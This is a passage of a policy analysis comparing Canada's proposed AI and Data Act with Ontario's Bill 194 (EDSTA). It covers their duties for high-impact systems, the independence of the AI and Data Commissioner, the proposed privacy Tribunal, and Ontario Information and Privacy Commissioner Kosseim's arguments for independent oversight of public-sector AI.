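| What they must do | Main duties in the Act, details in regulations | Fuller duties in the Act, details in regulations | Subjects in the Act, most content in regulations |
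| Banned uses | No list, but general offences | No list, but general offences | Whatever regulations prohibit |

EDSTA leaves the most undecided, because the Act alone does not determine which institutions must follow its AI rules. The 2022 version of AIDA identified who would be responsible and what they would have to do, but without criteria for high-impact systems, its main duties would have been as inactive as EDSTA's. The 2023 amendments came closest to a compromise, because Parliament would have approved an initial list of classes of high-impact systems and cabinet could have updated it without a new Act. The drawback is that cabinet could also have removed a class without Parliament's approval.

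### Guidance in place of regulations

Ontario has since made regulations under EDSTA, but not on AI. Hicks Morley's *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026) describes two that the government filed in March 2026 and took effect on 1 July. One requires hospitals, universities, school boards and some other bodies to assess their cyber security and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The other requires school boards to notify parents, or students aged 16 and 17, when they share a student's digital information with an outside software provider. The software could be an AI product, but the regulation does not govern how the AI works. In September 2026 the OECD entry still described AI rules as coming "if regulations are approved".

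Ontario published an internal policy, the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive, in early 2025. Kosseim said its principles "borrow heavily" from her office's recommendations and took this as a sign that the government was listening. According to the Ontario government's web page *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*, the directive covers ministries and provincial agencies. Other organisations can use its principles in their own policies, but it does not bind universities, school boards or municipalities. Kosseim wanted enforceable regulations that would also cover municipalities and the broader public sector.

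Her office and the Ontario Human Rights Commission issued guidance, the Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence, in January 2026. Lerners LLP's *AI Governance Reimagined* describes the principles as expectations for how public institutions design, deploy, govern and retire AI systems. In April, Parsons, the IPC's technology director, advised organisations to follow these and similar principles until EDSTA had detailed rules. Urosevic reported that Parsons recommended removing identifying details from training data or using synthetic data, agreeing with vendors on whether they may train on personal information, and assessing the risks before using a system.

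The IPC can enforce some of this through existing privacy law, as the McMaster case showed. It has much less power where AI involves no personal information. The Ontario government uses AI to monitor air and water quality, for example, and such a system could be unreliable without affecting anyone's privacy.

In September 2026, Canada's federal, provincial and territorial (FPT) privacy regulators applied the same six principles to medicine in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research*. They warned that AI could give false diagnoses, especially to patients from groups poorly represented in the training data. They asked governments to require everyone who develops, buys or uses AI in health care to have a governance system based on risk assessments. They also said developers should know where their training data came from, make the most protective privacy settings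 the default, and give users a way to challenge the AI's output.

The resolution calls for action but does not bind developers. EDSTA places its duties on public institutions, so even full AI regulations under it would affect developers only indirectly. AIDA's health care class would have applied to them directly if they sold their systems across a provincial or national border, except where medical device rules already covered the use.

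## Who should enforce AI law, and how independent they should be

AIDA would have placed duties directly on AI companies, but the official overseeing those companies would have worked for the federal industry department, which also promotes AI. Ontario's law has a different problem, because the provincial government oversees its own institutions. Kosseim has repeatedly argued that public-sector AI needs an independent regulator, but there is no known record of her making that argument about AIDA.

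A regulator's independence depends on who appoints and can remove them, who can tell them what to do, and who can overturn their decisions. Powers matter too, since a regulator who needs a minister to issue an order or a fine cannot act alone. On nearly every point, AIDA's AI and Data Commissioner would have been weaker than Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner:

| | AIDA's Commissioner, 2022 text | AIDA's Commissioner, 2023 amendments | Ontario's Commissioner |
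|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Minister could designate a departmental official | Same | Legislative Assembly, for a five-year term |
| Removal | No protection in the Act | Same | Only for cause |
| Direction | Assisted the minister | Could investigate without the minister's approval | Takes no direction from ministers |
| Orders | Only if the minister delegated the power | Could demand information and audits, but the minister kept orders to fix or shut down systems | Binding orders under access and privacy laws |
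| Fines | Regulations would decide who could impose penalties | Same | Penalties under the health privacy law |
| Review | Courts for orders, regulations for penalties | Same | Courts |

### A regulator inside the industry department

The 2022 text said little about the AI and Data Commissioner, a title the minister could give to a senior official in the department but did not have to. The minister held all the enforcement powers and could delegate them, as Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice (2023) show in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, a marked-up copy of the Act. The minister could demand records, make a company pay for an audit, and order it to stop using a high-impact system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. Breaking the main duties was also an offence, but only a court could impose the fines, which could reach $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever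 was greater.

One witness told INDU that the AI and Data Commissioner would not be independent of the minister and could not make public decisions independently, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Staff at the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada saw a possible conflict of interest, "real or perceived", because the minister's department also promoted the AI industry. For example, the department might have been reluctant to shut down a product made by a company it had just persuaded to invest in Canada.

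Champagne acknowledged both concerns in his November 2023 letter to INDU, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published with the amendments. The amendments would have let the Commissioner audit a company on reasonable grounds to believe that it had broken the law or was likely to. During an audit, the Commissioner could have entered business premises, copied data and tested AI systems. The minister could have requested an audit, but the Commissioner would have had to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no grounds for one. The Commissioner would also have published an annual report on enforcement.

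These were improvements, but the minister would have kept the power to make a company correct a violation or withdraw a system. If the Commissioner had found that a hiring tool discriminated against women, the Commissioner could not have stopped its use unless the minister agreed or had delegated the power. The post also remained optional, and if the minister designated nobody, the minister would have exercised the Commissioner's powers.

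The government justified this design mainly by the need for coordination. It planned a centre of expertise, separate from the department's other work, that would track new risks and support other regulators. The amendments would have let the Commissioner exchange information with the authorities for privacy, human rights, competition, broadcasting, banking, health and transport. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* described AIDA as the first step towards a system meant "to guide AI innovation in a positive direction", which suggests the government saw regulation and industrial policy as closely related.

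Coordination was a sensible goal, since a single hiring tool can raise both privacy and human rights problems, but an independent commissioner could have shared information under the same rules. A better argument for ministerial control is that a minister who shuts down a product has to answer for it in Parliament. That accountability is a good reason for ministers to set policy, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether a particular company has broken the law.

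### The dispute over the Tribunal

The Tribunal in Part 2 of the bill raised a separate question about privacy enforcement, and AIDA gave it no role.

Under PIPEDA, the federal Privacy Commissioner cannot issue binding orders or fines. If a company ignores a recommendation, the commissioner or the person who complained may be able to take the case to the Federal Court, which hears it afresh. The CPPA would have let the commissioner issue orders, which companies could have appealed to the Tribunal. If the Tribunal found an error, it could have replaced the commissioner's decision with its own. Cabinet would have appointed the Tribunal's three to six members on the minister's recommendation, and at least three would have needed experience in information and privacy law. The only recourse after a Tribunal ruling would have been judicial review in the Federal Court.

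McEvoy, the British Columbia commissioner, told INDU at meeting 104 that the courts should review the federal commissioner's orders directly, as they already did in the provinces. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said court review had been "more than sufficient" to protect everyone's rights there, and that the Tribunal would add unnecessary expense and delay.

He also wanted regulators to coordinate their penalties when a company broke privacy law in several provinces, so that the total was proportionate and did not punish the same conduct twice. He said this would be impossible if the Tribunal set the federal fine, because it would not be in a position to coordinate with other authorities. This was partly a concern about the future, since Quebec was the first jurisdiction in Canada to give its privacy regulator the power to fine, and McEvoy was still asking British Columbia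 to do the same. The Tribunal might have taken a Quebec fine into account, because it would have had to consider a company's ability to pay, but the two bodies could not have planned their penalties together.

McLeod, Alberta's commissioner, worried that appeals to the Tribunal might affect joint investigations. Federal and provincial offices had already investigated Clearview AI, Tim Hortons and Facebook together. If they had reached a joint conclusion about a company under the new law, the company might have persuaded the Tribunal to replace the federal decision while Alberta's order stayed in force. Separate court reviews can also produce different results, but the Tribunal would have added another way for this to happen.

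The best argument for the Tribunal is fairness. An office that investigates a company and accuses it of breaking the law should not necessarily decide the case and set a penalty worth millions of dollars. The federal commissioner's staff expected that the new power to make orders would require some restructuring to avoid seeming unfair. The Tribunal's specialist members might also understand privacy law better than a judge who rarely deals with it.

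Alberta has dealt with this problem inside the commissioner's office. About 85 per cent of its reviews and complaints settle informally, McLeod said. Separate adjudicators hear the rest from the beginning, without access to what happened in mediation. Their orders are final, although a court can review them. McLeod thought this finality encouraged people to settle.

Alberta's experience suggests that the Tribunal was unnecessary for ordinary orders. The case for it was stronger for large fines, which Alberta's experience does not cover. The federal commissioner's office proposed a more limited change, sending reviews of Tribunal decisions straight to the Federal Court of Appeal and skipping one level of court.

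Bill C-36, the 2026 privacy bill, drops the Tribunal. According to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*, a new commissioner would take over private-sector privacy from the existing federal office. That commissioner could start investigations as well as respond to complaints, and companies would have to hand over their privacy management programs on request (JURIST, *Canada bill would shift private-sector privacy enforcement to new data regulator*, 2026). The bill has no equivalent of the AI and Data Commissioner.

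### Kosseim's case for independent oversight in Ontario

Kosseim set out her argument most fully in June 2024, in the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Written Submission on Bill 194* (2024), while the bill was before the Ontario legislature. She objected that the government alone would check whether public bodies followed its AI rules, and that the bill provided no enforcement or consequences for breaking them. This "self-governing model", she wrote, was not what Ontarians would reasonably expect for activities that put their fundamental rights at risk.

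The powers she requested were fairly modest. She wanted the law to:

- confirm that her office's existing powers under privacy and access laws applied to the public bodies the new Act covered
- require the minister to consult her office before making regulations or directives that might affect privacy or access rights
- require the minister to send her office reports of significant cyber incidents that might involve personal information
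- let employees report violations to her office or to an official designated by the minister, with protection against reprisals.

In November, Kosseim told the legislature's Standing Committee on Justice Policy that oversight would be "credible in the eyes of Ontarians" only if public institutions answered to an independent body. She asked for an explicit role for her office on "the significant privacy implications of AI". She also wanted more people to be able to complain. As drafted, the bill's changes to provincial privacy law gave that right only to people notified of a privacy breach. Someone who thought a ministry was collecting too much information, or using inaccurate information, could not complain.

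She was also concerned about conflicting rules. The bill let the government regulate how school boards and children's aid societies handled children's digital information, but her office could already issue orders on the same subject. Under the bill, other laws would prevail in a conflict, which protected her existing powers, but she wanted to prevent conflicts from arising.

Much of her case rested on public trust, and she offered little direct evidence that internal oversight fails. Her written submission cites two scandals as examples of the harm automated decisions can cause: Australia's Robodebt scheme, which unlawfully pursued welfare recipients, and the Dutch child benefits affair, which led the government to resign. In both cases, a government harmed people through its own system, and it would be hard to rely on the same government to find and correct such mistakes.

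Todd McCarthy, the minister responsible for Bill 194, told the justice committee that the government had designed the bill to be as "nimble and dynamic" as the technology. He promised more consultation before any regulations (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, 2024). That does not explain why the government should itself check whether its own institutions follow the rules.

The bill became law on 25 November 2024 without the oversight clause she wanted. The only significant amendment since its introduction excluded the Legislative Assembly from the definition of a public-sector entity, according to a law firm's analysis cited in *New Ontario law regulating AI in public sector has significant shortcomings* (Singh, 2024). Kosseim responded in a blog post that the lack of transparency and explicit independent oversight should concern Ontarians. She also wrote that people still had no clear way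 to complain to her office about the misuse of their information, including through AI.

Her office can still use its existing privacy powers, but it lacks a clear mandate to enforce the AI rules themselves.

### Whether a privacy commissioner is the right regulator

Kosseim's argument needs careful examination because she was asking for a larger role for her own office. Regulators benefit from wider powers and larger budgets, and they may overestimate how much their own work can solve. But the Dais, a policy think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, had less to gain and reached a similar conclusion. It recommended an independent commissioner or regulator for the Act, with enough resources and technical expertise, and suggested the IPC as one possibility. Kosseim's main request was also to confirm powers she already had, so it is hard to dismiss as an attempt to expand her office.

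A more serious problem is that AI can cause harm without violating anyone's privacy. A ministry could lawfully collect accurate information about benefit applicants and still use a system that treats disabled people unfairly. The Law Commission of Ontario (2024) pointed out that Bill 194 mentioned privacy but not human rights. It also warned that the bill excluded AI used in courts and criminal justice, so police could adopt facial recognition or predictive policing without safeguards. Giving the IPC authority over privacy alone would not fix either problem.

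In her May 2025 speech, Kosseim called for a regulator with a broader role, an independent body that could enforce all six of her AI principles, including safety and human rights, and order institutions to make corrections. She did not say there that this body had to be her office, the IPC. The IPC could do the job if the legislature gave it a wider mandate and staff with the right expertise, or it could share the work with the Ontario Human Rights Commission. Her 2024 proposal would have been easier to adopt but would have left some of the most serious harms without an independent regulator.

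The federal privacy commissioner's staff understood that AIDA was not meant to address privacy risks specifically. That was a good reason to create a separate AI regulator instead of giving the work to the privacy commissioner, but it did not justify putting the regulator inside the industry department.

### What she said about AIDA's regulator

Kosseim is not known to have commented on the AI and Data Commissioner or on the Tribunal. In her June 2024 submission, she criticised AIDA for leaving important duties to regulations, calling it a "cautionary tale" for Ontario, but she did not discuss who would enforce those duties. She also did not raise AIDA's enforcement when she mentioned Bill C-27 to the justice committee five months later.

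Her argument about Ontario would apply only partly to AIDA. She objected to a government policing its own use of AI, whereas AIDA's Commissioner would have policed private companies. The federal conflict of interest came from the department's role in promoting those companies, which she did not address in her comments on Bill 194.
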